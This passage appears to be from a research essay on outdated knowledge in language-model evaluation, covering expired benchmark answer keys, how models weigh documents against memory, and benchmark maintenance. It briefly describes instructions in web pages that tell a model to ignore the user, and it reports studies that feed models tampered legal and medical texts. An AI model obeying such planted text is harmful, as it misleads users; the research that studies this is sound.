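If the newer version is right for every item in a benchmark, a model can get full marks by always choosing it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), for instance, measures how often models adopt a library's updated function after reading about the change. This reasonably tests whether models can update, but it can't detect a model that would also use the new function in a project pinned to the old release. Cymbler and colleagues' tax questions have the opposite limitation, because the current text lacks the answer to 208 of the 209.

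The mix of items can largely determine the score. Suppose a model is right on 80 per cent of the items that need the newer version and 20 per cent of those that need the older one, roughly the pattern in the Chinese cases. If $r$ is the share of items that need the newer version, then

$$\text{score} = 80r + 20(1-r)$$

The same model scores 74 per cent when nine items in ten need the newer version, 50 per cent when half do, and 26 per cent when one in ten does. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy on items that need the newer version separately from accuracy on items that need the superseded one.

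Evaluators can go further by pairing items that differ only in the date, as Ahmed and colleagues did in their date-only control. The motorist's blood sample could be taken in March 2017 in one item and March 2018 in the other, and the tenant could send the email in February 2024 or February 2025. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both items correctly.

| How the model chooses | Newer version needed | Older version needed | Both items in a pair |
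|---|---|---|---|
| Always the newer version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always the older version | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| By the version in force | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Pairs in which nothing changed between the two dates are also useful, because they catch a model that treats every rule as amended. Other pairs can use a date when no version was in force. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), which sets out criteria for legal search systems, requires a system to report this instead of returning the current text. *LexKairos* (2026) includes a task on whether a particular version of a statute was in force at a given time, so evaluators can mix items with yes and no answers. Some legal items should also cover the exceptions in which a court applies a newer provision to earlier events. Without them, a system that only compares dates would get full marks.

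## How should a model weigh an authoritative but outdated source against what it knows?

A date filter can choose between versions of a statute because each version has a start date and an end date. Most documents have no such dates, and a search often finds only one version. If that version contradicts the model's stored knowledge, how far the model should trust each depends on what kind of authority the document has, how often facts of that sort change, and what the user wants to know.

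### Rules and reports

Some sources establish the facts they state, while others only describe them. If a ministry's subsidy schedule sets a payment of 300 euros per hectare, farmers are owed that amount because of the schedule. Even a ten-year-old schedule is correct until a new one takes effect. The World Factbook's figure for Peru's population had no effect on how many people lived there, so it became less accurate as the population changed, even though no one had issued a replacement.

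For the schedule, the model has to work out whether a replacement was in force on the as-of date. If it remembers a rate of 280 euros but knows of no amendment, it should use the schedule's 300 euros, since its memory is at best a second-hand report of the same rule. It should give more weight to a memory of an amendment, because an amendment could mean the schedule no longer applies. For the almanac, the decision depends on how likely the fact is to have changed since the snapshot date.

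Finding out whether a rule still applies can be difficult. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) used seven kinds of link between acts in EUR-Lex, the official database of European Union law. One act may repeal another explicitly or by implication, correct its text, or extend its validity. An extended act can remain in force past the end date printed in its own text, so a model that relies on that date would wrongly discard it.

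A copy of a rule is only a report of the rule. The copy in a company's files may contain a typing error or lack last year's amendment, but neither changes what farmers are owed. Other documents both report facts and set rules. A clinical guideline reports what the evidence supports, but a hospital that adopts it also makes it the local protocol, so "What is our protocol?" and "What is the best treatment?" can have different answers. A benchmark's answer key likewise determines the score but only reports the facts.

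### Working out the odds

When a source only reports, simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of which answer to believe. Suppose an almanac was right about 98 per cent of facts of a certain kind when it appeared six years ago. The model's stored knowledge was right about 85 per cent of them one year ago. If a share $r$ of such facts changes each year, the chances that the almanac ($s$) and the model ($m$) are right today are

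$$s = 0.98\,(1-r)^6 \qquad m = 0.85\,(1-r)$$

The two give different answers. If their errors are independent and exactly one of them is right, the odds in favour of the model are

$$\frac{m\,(1-s)}{s\,(1-m)}$$

The fraction is the chance that the model is right and the almanac wrong, divided by the chance of the reverse.

| Facts that change each year | Almanac still right | Model still right | Odds |
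|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 84% | 2.2 to 1 for the almanac |
| 2.8% | 83% | 83% | Even |
| 10% | 52% | 77% | 3 to 1 for the model |
| 25% | 17% | 64% | 8 to 1 for the model |

When the holders of an office serve four years on average, the office has about a 25 per cent chance of changing hands in a given year, while countries rarely move their capitals. An outdated almanac can therefore be more reliable than the model's own knowledge about a country's capital but not about its ministers.

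The independence assumption fails even if the almanac and the model learned the fact separately, because a change in the past year would make both wrong, but the formula treats that year as a separate risk for each. Counting only the five years between their dates moves the odds to 4.1 to 1 in favour of the model at a 10 per cent annual rate of change, and to 2.4 to 1 in favour of the almanac at 1 per cent. At the higher rate, there is also at least a 10 per cent chance that neither answer is right.

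The assumption fails most seriously when the model learned the fact from the almanac itself. The model's agreement with the almanac then adds no evidence, and at a 10 per cent rate of change the almanac's answer still has only a 52 per cent chance of being right. If they disagree, the model has probably misremembered, and its answer is no evidence of a change. But if the model learned the fact from a later edition, a disagreement is good evidence that the fact has changed. A model usually can't tell which edition it learned from. Cheng and colleagues found years-old Wikipedia pages in newer training data, which shows how easily old copies get in.

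The 85 per cent figure also has to fit the subject. Models averaged 26 per cent on organisations in Zhu and colleagues' tests, and with that figure and a 10 per cent rate of change, the odds become 3.6 to 1 in favour of the almanac. Assuming a constant rate of change is also a simplification, because elections and guideline revisions often follow a timetable. If a mayor can serve only one five-year term, a six-year-old list is almost certainly wrong about who holds the office.

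### Three positions

One position is that the model should follow the source it receives. The operator chose that source and can read it, correct it and show it to a regulator, but nobody can inspect a model's memory in the same way. If a guideline is out of date, replacing one file corrects every later answer. A model that sometimes overrode the file would hide the problem from the person who could fix it. The model may also be wrong to judge a source outdated, as Llama-3.1-8B often was about current medical documents in Ahmed and colleagues' test.

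Another view is that the model should give its best estimate of the truth. People usually consult a document to learn about the world, and an operator who loaded a guideline in 2020 did not decide then to give patients 2020 advice in 2026. Users often don't know which documents an assistant searches, so they can't judge whether those documents are current. Tracing a wrong answer to its source also does little to help someone who has already acted on it.

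The remaining position is that the model should report the source's answer with its date, mention the change it suspects, and check for a newer source if it can. Odds of 3 to 1 still leave a one in four chance that the model is wrong, and a single search may show which answer is right. If the model can't search, the user at least learns of the conflict and may know how to resolve it. The drawbacks are longer answers and needless warnings, which users may learn to ignore.

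How sure a model should be before it leaves out the warning depends on the cost of a mistake. If a confident wrong answer does $w$ times as much harm as a needless warning, and a warning prevents that harm, the model should warn whenever its chance of being right is below

$$\frac{w}{w+1}$$

For a pub quiz, $w$ might be 1, so a model that is 75 per cent sure can answer without a warning, but for a drug dose $w$ might be 20, and the model should warn unless it is more than 95 per cent sure.

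### Three requests

Neither a document nor a model's memory is enough on its own to answer a clinician's question about dosage. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 milligrams, but the model recalled 20. Given a document with the correct limit, the model would have been right to follow it over its memory. If the limit had changed since the document's date, the reverse could have been true. The clinician needs the document's figure and date, along with a warning that the model recalls a different figure and preferably the result of a search. The warning is worth the few seconds it takes to read because the wrong figure could harm a patient.

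Summarizing an old report is different. The model should follow the report because the user asked what it contains. If a 2018 report describes China as the most populous country, an accurate summary must too. Changing "China" to "India" would misrepresent the report, even though the sentence would be true today. The model can add a note after the summary that India has since overtaken China. If another program will process the summary, even a note may cause problems, and the operator can handle the date separately.

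For a fact newer than the model's cutoff, the source is usually more trustworthy than the model's knowledge. Suppose the almanac in the calculation came out last month and the model's knowledge is 18 months old. With the same starting reliabilities, the odds are about 13 to 1 for the almanac if facts change at 10 per cent a year, and 9 to 1 at 1 per cent. Best-estimate reasoning therefore gives the same answer as following the source, if the model accounts for the age of its knowledge. A search is still worthwhile for an important claim from an unfamiliar website, but a warning on every recent fact would make the assistant tiresome to use.

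No single position handles all three requests well. A sensible first step is to establish whether the user is asking about the document or about the world. If the question is about the world, the model should consider the source's authority, how likely the source and its own knowledge are each to be right, and how much harm an error would do. When the answer matters and neither is overwhelmingly likely to be right, the best default is to report the conflict and check it. An operator's instruction to answer only from company documents need not rule this out, because "The 2019 guideline sets a limit of 30 milligrams" follows the instruction and lets the user see how old the information is.

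### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, announced the latest version, organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that this includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. A new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) added that the guidance covers context from tools, which many systems use to supply retrieved documents. A model also needs to understand what the user wants before it can choose between a faithful summary and an up-to-date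 answer.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed outdated information among the causes of uncertainty and told the model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It ranked possible replies from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Hedging therefore does some harm when the model is right, but less than a confident mistake does.

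In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI marked the reply 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, as a violation because the model's knowledge was probably out of date. In the recommended reply, the model searches the web and gives an estimate of 6,972,807 as of 8 January 2025, naming its source. That estimate is 14 per cent higher, and Paraguay's population can't plausibly have grown that much in little more than two years, so most of the gap must come from a disagreement between the census and the estimate. The newer figure isn't necessarily more accurate, and a careful reply would have mentioned both.

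The same version tells the model not to make unrequested changes when it translates, reformats or transforms a text in some other way. In a chat, the model may point out an apparent mistake, but when a program will use the output, it should just do the task. With an old report, the model would therefore leave the outdated statement in place and perhaps add a note. OpenAI's advice is close to reporting and checking when the question is about the world, and close to following the source when the task is to work on a given text.

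The Model Spec also ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* calls this ranking the Chain of Command and describes it as a way to decide which instructions apply. In the spec's October 2025 version, retrieved text has no authority to give instructions by default. This protects against instructions in a web page to ignore the user, but the page can still be an excellent source of facts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a user's mistaken belief that a superseded rule still applies.

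OpenAI has revised its Model Spec at least three times since October 2025, so the wording of some rules may have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the latest version with its predecessor and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. As KIberblick pointed out, OpenAI acknowledges in the latest version that its deployed models do not yet fully follow it.

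### How models have balanced documents and memory

According to Wu, Wu and Zou, Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that language models strongly preferred what they had learned in training, even when a passage they were given contained a different answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that models could favor either the document or their memory, depending on how the researchers presented the conflicting information. Summarizing such work in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, Özer and Yıldız (2025) noted that models tend to accept a coherent document but fall back on memory when the input contains evidence for both answers, and that larger models fall back on memory more.

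*ClashEval* tested how models weigh a document against their own knowledge, both when the document is wrong and when the model is. Wu, Wu and Zou wrote 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contained the answer. They then altered the passages, for example by multiplying a number by a factor from 0.1 to 10. The table separates cases in which only the model's first answer was right from those in which only the document was right.

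| Model (2024 or earlier) | Followed the document when only memory was right | Followed the document when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

In this test, Claude Opus followed wrong documents half as often as GPT-4o but made equally good use of correct ones. Claude Opus averaged 74 per cent across the two situations and GPT-4o 62. A model that followed every document would have averaged 50, scoring 0 when the document was wrong and 100 when it was correct.

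In *ClashEval*, models relied less on a document when they assigned a high probability to their own answer and when the document's value was far from it. GPT-4o accepted a false olanzapine limit of 45 milligrams but rejected one of 300. Both are useful signs of error, but neither depends on the document's age. An outdated figure was once correct and is often close to the current one, so it will seldom look absurd. Outdated documents would probably be harder for models to reject than many of the altered ones in the study.

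A model can answer a question correctly from memory but get it wrong when given a document, even if the document is correct. Özer and Yıldız asked Llama-3.1-70B questions about particular years, such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014. The model answered 62 per cent correctly from memory. On those questions, its accuracy was 83 per cent when the prompt included a Wikipedia page from soon after the year in question, and 76 per cent with the latest version of the page. The earlier pages contained the right answer, so the 17 per cent of answers that the model got wrong with them probably came from confusion or misreading. Supplying only the most relevant passages raised these accuracies to 92 and 90 per cent. In studies of misleading documents, some errors may also come from confusion or misreading rather than from the model trusting the document.

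### Deference to legal texts

Molfetta and colleagues tested how far seven models trust official-looking legal texts. Their 1,127 multiple-choice questions ask about the legal effect of one EU act on another. Each model answered from memory, then with the correct texts of both acts, then with altered versions. The altered versions changed details such as effective dates and exceptions to suggest a wrong option without stating it. The prompt did not require the models to follow the texts, and explicitly allowed them to discount anything that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading. For comparison, the models also answered medical exam questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

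| Model | Law, from memory | Law, correct texts | Law, altered texts | Medicine, from memory | Medicine, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 11.9 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 18.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 18.8 |

When given altered legal texts, three of these models scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. GPT-OSS 120B must have got wrong at least 79 per cent of the legal questions it had answered correctly from memory, though some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Even when only a fifth of the legal material was altered, the smaller GPT-OSS 20B scored 35.7 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent from memory.

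For most of the models, Molfetta and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the problem is worst in law. With altered texts, four of the seven models scored lower in medicine than in law, and five fell further below their memory scores in medicine. The two GPT-OSS models are the clear exceptions.

The claim that larger models defer more is also weak. GPT-OSS 120B scored almost the same as the 20B version with altered legal texts (13.4 and 13.7 per cent), and Qwen-3 8B did slightly better than the 4B version. Llama-3.1 8B resisted the altered texts best, but it also made the least use of correct ones, so some of its apparent resistance may be a failure to process their contents.

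The models deserve some leniency here because a statute makes the law, so a model that sees what looks like the official text has good reason to prefer it to a vague memory. A lawyer given a skilfully forged regulation might do the same. The study shows that models are poor at detecting tampering, even when they have permission to be suspicious. An outdated statute, however, is genuine, and the sign that it no longer applies is usually in another document. The experiment did not test whether models would remember that document or look for it.

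### The cost of scepticism

Training or prompting models to doubt old sources can also make them doubt true news. Karpathy's session with Gemini 3 is an extreme case, and GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged most of the recent papers in Kim, Brendel and Reizinger's bibliography test. In both cases, the model treated the limits of its knowledge as evidence against a true claim.

Suppose a sceptical rule makes a model reject a share $d$ of outdated sources and a share $f$ of current ones when they conflict with its memory. If accepting an outdated source and rejecting a current one do equal harm, the rule is worthwhile only when the share of conflicts that come from outdated sources is above

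$$\frac{f}{d+f}$$

With $d$ at 70 per cent and $f$ at 20 per cent, the threshold is 22 per cent. An assistant that searches an old archive for current facts could easily exceed that, but one that reads the day's news would not, because most of its conflicts come from changes in the world since its training. The same instruction to be sceptical could therefore improve the first assistant's answers and make the second's worse.

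To do better than a general rule, the model has to compare today's date, the source's date and its own training cutoff. It should not fully trust the source's date, because anyone can put a recent date on a false or outdated page. For a claim with serious consequences, a second source that did not copy the first is better evidence than a date.

A model can't tell whether a source is outdated from how surprising its claims are. A model trained before October 2026 would have learned that most specialists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If it rejected whatever conflicted most strongly with its memory, it would reject an accurate report that the hypothesis had been refuted. It might also accept an outdated 2025 textbook, because everything in it would look familiar.

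## How can evaluators find answers that have expired?

Experts can't recheck every item in an old answer key each month, so a practical routine starts with automated checks on the whole key and has people review the suspicious items. Every check misses some expired answers, and an item that passes an early check may never reach the later ones.

### Sorting questions by whether the answer can change

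In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev et al. (2025) trained a small classifier, EG-E5, to separate "evergreen" questions, whose answers stay the same, from "mutable" ones. Linguists labelled the questions, most of which came from people's conversations with an AI assistant. On 1,270 test questions, translated into seven languages, EG-E5 had an average F1 score of 0.906, where 1 is perfect and random labels score 0.637. The best general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored 0.875, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807.

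If accuracy is close to the F1 score, EG-E5 misclassifies about 9 questions in 100. Two thirds of these mistakes label a permanent question as changeable, such as the area of Liechtenstein, and only waste a check. The other third, about 3 questions in 100, do more harm because they label a changeable question as permanent, which removes it from every later check. Examples include questions about the world's most popular social network and the number of works Stephen King has written.

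Classifiers also give different estimates of how many questions have answers that can change. EG-E5 labels 18 per cent of Natural Questions and 6 per cent of TriviaQA as mutable, compared with the 10 and 2 per cent that Jiang and colleagues found time-sensitive. Their sorting missed no time-sensitive questions in the cases that people checked, but they used a strict definition. If the wider definition is right, the expired share of each whole benchmark could be higher than their figures suggest.

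A finer classification could tell an evaluator how often to recheck each item. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, asked models to place 4,031 questions in twelve classes, from "within an hour" to "never". The most accurate model chose the exact class for 52 per cent of them and came within one class for 79 per cent. The labels were uncertain, since a language model wrote them and graduate students agreed with only 76 per cent of the labels in a sample. For 1,121 questions, the rate of change depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for instance, can change hourly during the Games but does not change between them.

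No classifier that reads only the question can anticipate a discovery like the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers.

### Checking that the source still stands

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tests 28 models on 142 questions about the rules that Australian clinicians must follow on subsidised medicines, billing, vaccination and similar matters. Each question has a source address, an access date, the exact sentence that supports the reference answer and the date the rule took effect. A program downloads each source again and checks that the sentence is still there.

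This check works when a publisher edits a page in place, as governments often do with lists of fees or subsidies, because the old sentence disappears when the rule changes. Ouyang and colleagues' comparison of monthly Wikipedia copies relies on the same principle. The check fails when the new rule appears in a different document and the old document stays online unchanged.

That is probably how *AusClinBench* got an expired answer about acute rheumatic fever, an illness that can damage the heart. Patients take antibiotics for years to prevent another episode. The question asks for the minimum duration of treatment for an Aboriginal teenager who has had one episode and has no heart disease. The reference answer, taken from a 2017 review in *Australian Prescriber*, was ten years or until age 21. In 2020 a new edition of the Australian guideline changed this to five years after the last episode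 or until age 21, whichever is longer, and the October 2026 edition keeps that rule. The reference answer was therefore out of date before Epstein ran the first model in July 2026.

Epstein reports that the program missed the change but doesn't explain why. It was probably because a published review rarely changes, so the quoted sentence was still on the page. Ralph and Currie, who helped write the review, returned to the subject in the same journal in *Therapeutics for rheumatic fever and rheumatic heart disease* (2022), but a program that only reopens the 2017 page will not find a later article. It would have been safer to quote the guideline itself and watch the page where its publisher announces new editions.

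Epstein found the error while examining the models' answers to 20 questions on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health. An earlier clue was that six correct answers to this question were labelled "foreign rule" in the July results, because they disagreed with the key and resembled another country's advice.

Under the old key, 19 of the 28 models gave the current answer, "five years", and got no point, while 8 got the point for giving the 2017 answer. Version 1.4.1, released on 23 October 2026, corrected the key and regraded the saved replies without rerunning any models. Eighteen of the 19 now get the point. The other still doesn't, because it also ticked the box for declining to answer.

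Epstein could not repair every result this way. Each model answers every question twice, once on its own and once with the text of the rule. The text supplied for this question was the 2017 passage, so version 1.4.1 treats all 28 results obtained with it as unmeasured.

By these counts, 18 models gained 0.7 points and 8 lost 0.7, so the gap between two models could change by about 1.5 points. The correction also affected the benchmark's main test, which is whether the leading model's 95 per cent confidence interval lies entirely below a 95 per cent pass mark. GPT-6 Astra Pro went from 126 to 127 correct answers out of 137, and its interval still includes the pass mark. It would now take two more wrong keys among its correct answers, rather than one, to produce the verdict that models fail.

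### When strong models disagree with the key

Evaluators who have already run several models can look for items where most of the models give the same answer and it differs from the reference answer. This takes almost no extra work and would have flagged the rheumatic fever question, but it would also have flagged items whose reference answers were right.

| Reference answer | What most models answered | Is the alarm justified? |
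|---|---|---|
| Expired (rheumatic fever) | The current rule, 19 of 28 | Yes |
| Current (an adult vaccine recommendation) | The previous rule, 25 of 28 | No |
| Correct (a billing question) | The same wrong answer, 8 of 9 | No |
| Expired, with models of about the same age | The same expired answer | There is no alarm |

The vaccine rule had changed recently, and all 28 models got it wrong from memory but right when given its text. If Epstein had used a majority vote to correct the answer key, the vote would have replaced a current answer with an expired one.

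Agreement among models is weak evidence that a reference answer has expired, because models make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Using only strong models doesn't solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

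Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate of shared error is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 10 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept the same false claim 1 per cent of the time. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 for models' written answers, which would raise that figure to about 3.3 per cent. Combining models from different developers lowered the correlation but had little effect on shared error. Adding more models may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about two votes' worth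 of independent information.

Outdated training text is one reason models share errors. Epstein classified 153 wrong answers from July but could not classify another 418. Of the 153, 66 per cent gave a superseded Australian rule.

The value of an alarm also depends on how many reference answers are wrong to begin with. Suppose a share $q$ of them is wrong. Most models agree on a different answer for a share $h$ of the wrong ones and a share $f$ of the right ones. The chance that a flagged reference answer is wrong is then

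$$\frac{qh}{qh + (1-q)f}$$

With $q$ at 5 per cent, $h$ at 60 per cent and $f$ at 5 per cent, the probability that the reference answer is wrong is about 39 per cent. That is almost eight times the probability before the alarm, which is a good reason to look at the source. But an evaluator who adopted the models' answer without checking would replace more right answers than wrong ones.

Evaluators can look for expired answers by comparing older and newer models. When older models match the answer key and newer ones agree on a different answer, the fact may have changed between their training cutoffs. Giving a model the source text can't show whether an answer has expired. If the text is out of date, a model that follows it will agree with the expired key, and the correct answer it gave without the text will look like a gap in its knowledge.

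Some disagreements are only about wording. An early version of *AusClinBench* marked "the entire limb" wrong because the key had "entire_limb". After Epstein converted nine such questions to a fixed list of options, cases in which a model was wrong both with and without the rule fell from 168 to 77. Choosing from a list is also easier, so wording doesn't account for the whole drop. Evaluators should still rule out differences in spelling and phrasing before they treat a disagreement as a sign that an answer may have expired.

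### Searching for the current answer

A program can also search the web for today's answer and compare it with the answer key. When a reviewer questioned whether benchmark maintainers could afford this, Jiang and colleagues reported a cost of $49.53 for 798 time-sensitive items from Natural Questions, or about 6 cents each. Search fees accounted for $48.50, and the other $1.03 paid for GPT-4o-mini to read Wikipedia pages. Another model ran on the researchers' own hardware at no charge. Repeating the process every quarter would cost about $200 a year, not counting that hardware or the time people spend on the results.

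How much time people spend on checking depends on the number of false alarms. Annotators found a one-in-ten error rate for these searches, but the true rate may be higher. They judged whether an answer reflected the evidence the search had found, so an answer copied faithfully from an outdated page would pass.

Suppose the search is wrong 10.5 per cent of the time and every wrong result differs from the key. If a quarter of the 798 reference answers have expired, the search flags about 200 answers correctly and about 63 by mistake, so roughly one flag in four is false. With a newer key in which only 3 per cent of the answers have expired, it flags about 24 correctly and 81 by mistake, so more than three quarters of the flags are false. A person who spent five minutes on each false flag would need almost seven hours to dismiss all 81.

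Newer models probably search better than the 2024 models in this pipeline. Epstein gave ten models live web search in July 2026, and all of them improved, reaching 84 to 95 per cent accuracy. Some questions were written so that the easiest answer to find was a superseded or foreign rule. But even a model with 95 per cent accuracy would flag more valid answers than expired ones if only 3 per cent of the answer key had expired.

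### Expert review

Experts can settle the cases that programs flag. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) tested this on MedCalc-Bench, whose questions ask for medical scores calculated from a patient's notes. Its makers had used GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts and had calculated the reference answers with scripts.

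Gemini 2.5 Pro first audited each of the 1,047 test answers five times. At least four of the five runs flagged 279 of them, or 26.6 per cent. The model then recalculated every answer without seeing the original. The runs agreed well enough to give a new answer for 887 questions. For 286 of these, either the new answer differed from the original by more than 5 per cent or the model judged that the notes did not allow a calculation. These 286 cases are the basis for the claim that at least 27 per cent of all reference answers are probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

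Three doctors then worked through 50 of the 286, chosen from those with the largest disagreements. One doctor handled each case, usually without seeing either answer. The original answer matched the doctor's in 10 cases and the recalculated one in 37. The flags were therefore correct about 80 per cent of the time, but replacing every flagged answer automatically would have left 13 of the 50 wrong. Recalculated answers can be wrong because five runs of one model can all misread a scoring rule in the same way.

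These results also suggest that "at least 27 per cent" is too high a minimum. If a fifth of all 286 flagged answers were right, about 229 of the 1,047 would be wrong, or 22 per cent. The true share could be higher, because 160 questions got no new answer and the doctors' comparison accepted a one-point difference on many whole-number scores. The errors are serious on either estimate, since four leading models scored 16 to 23 points lower with the original answers than with the revised ones.

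Few of the errors that Ye and colleagues describe came from answers going out of date. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a patient's haemoglobin level for albumin, a different blood protein, and produced a physically impossible value. One script counted part of a coma score twice. For other questions, the notes lacked the information needed to calculate the score. These answers were wrong from the start, so the 27 per cent can't serve as the expired share $p$ in the formula for score distortion.

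The study includes one rule that changed, which converts a dose of methadone into an equivalent dose of morphine. Older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) multiplied daily doses above 60 milligrams by 12. The current guidance multiplies by 4.7 and warns that the conversion becomes unreliable at high doses. For 70 milligrams of methadone a day, the old rule gives 840 milligrams of morphine and the new one gives 329. Documents from Maryland and Utah in 2025 still reflected the older rule, so an answer that has expired under CDC guidance may still be correct under state guidance.

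Reviewers should label each faulty answer as expired or mistaken, and record when and where an expired one applied. The albumin answer is mistaken, while the ten-year rule for rheumatic fever counts as expired because it was correct until 2020, even though it was already out of date when Epstein wrote the key.

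## Should a benchmark be frozen, refreshed or dated?

An evaluator who corrects one expired answer will soon have to correct others, so a benchmark needs a policy for its whole answer key. Policies differ in what they keep fixed between tests, and this determines which scores an evaluator can compare.

| Policy | What stays the same | Scores that can be compared | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the key | Questions and answers | All of them | Answers expire |
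| Put the as-of date in each question | Questions and answers | All of them | Says little about current knowledge |
| Store answers with validity intervals | Questions and the history of each answer | Those for the same as-of date | Someone has to research and extend the history |
| Refresh the answers | Questions | Those from the same version | Regular checking |
| Replace the questions | The method of writing them | Those from the same edition | New questions each time, of uncertain difficulty |
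| Retire the benchmark | An archived copy | Past scores with each other | Users need a successor |

A benchmark described as "dynamic" doesn't necessarily have current answers. Builders also use the word for other reasons, and *DeepFact* (2026) points out that some builders add questions designed to defeat the latest models.

### When a fixed key is the right choice

Freezing a benchmark gives the cleanest comparison between models because they all get the same questions and answer key. Another researcher can repeat the test years later, knowing that a change in the score can't come from a change in the questions. The answer key also stays correct for questions about what a given text says, since the text doesn't change.

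In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used fixed sets of documents to study what misleads a model when the documents it sees include the right answer. GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, answered 64.2 per cent of the questions correctly when it saw only documents that supported the answer. Its score fell to 56.8 per cent when the researchers added outdated pages, and to 51.4 per cent when they added a more varied mix of misleading pages. As with BrowseComp-Plus, a fixed collection lets researchers attribute the difference to what they changed.

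A fixed set can still reward the wrong skill. Hu and colleagues found that in two earlier collections, including the one Ouyang and colleagues built from Wikipedia, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could do well by always trusting the newest document.

### Putting the date in the question

Ouyang and colleagues call a question such as "Who is the President of the USA?" present-anchored, because it is implicitly about the present. A time-situated question states the time it is about, so its answer can stay correct permanently.

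*JFinBench* (2026), which uses Japanese certification exams in finance, puts the date in the prompt. For one accountancy exam, the prompt gives both the exam date, 24 May 2026, and the date that determines which laws and standards apply, 1 April 2026. The exam date alone would not be enough, because a rule could have changed in the seven weeks between the two dates. An evaluator can still use this answer key in 2030, and the builders can add newer exams without making the older ones wrong.

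The date has to be precise, because the correct answer can change within a year. For two of the three datasets in their live-search test, Hu and colleagues told models to answer "as of" a given year, and to use the end of that year if they needed an exact date. They also told the judge not to replace the reference answers with newer facts. Peru had two presidents in 2016, Ollanta Humala until 28 July and Pedro Pablo Kuczynski afterwards. Under the end-of-year rule, "Humala" would be the wrong answer for 2016, although he was president for more than half the year.

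In the same test, Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers to questions that two leading systems had failed. Of the faulty annotations they found, the answer had since changed in 76 per cent, and the cited page no longer supported the answer in another 10 per cent. The third dataset's questions had no year added, so these figures don't show how many of the faults a date would have prevented.

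### Rewriting the Peru question

Zhang and colleagues found that WebQSP gives Humala as the reference answer to "Who is the president of Peru now?" An evaluator can turn this into a dated question in five steps.

1. Decide what the question should test. To test knowledge of current officeholders, keep "now" and refresh the answer. To test knowledge of the past, or attention to dates, replace "now" with a date.
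2. Choose an as-of date when the old answer was true, well away from a handover. For Humala, 1 January 2016 works.
3. Find the validity interval. Humala took office on 28 July 2011 and left on 28 July 2016.
4. Record a source that gives both dates, quote the relevant sentence and note the access date. *CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for RAG systems, similarly records when its annotators searched for an answer and the address of a page that contains it.
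5. Set a review date, when someone will check the record again.

| Field | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who is the president of Peru now? | Who was the president of Peru on 1 January 2016? |
| Reference answer | Ollanta Humala | Ollanta Humala |
| Validity interval | None | From 28 July 2011 until 28 July 2016 |
| Source | Freebase | An official record of the term, with the sentence quoted |
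| Access date | None | 5 December 2026 |
| Review date | None | 5 December 2027 |

The rewritten question needs review only once a year because the period it covers has ended, so a reviewer only has to look for mistakes. The "now" version needs much more frequent checks. Waiting until the next scheduled election to check it would not be safe, since by June 2025 six other people had held the office after Humala.

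Suppose an evaluator ran the different versions of the question on 15 June 2025, when Dina Boluarte was president.

| How the model answers | "Now", old key (Humala) | "Now", refreshed key (Boluarte) | "On 1 January 2016" (Humala) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always for today | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
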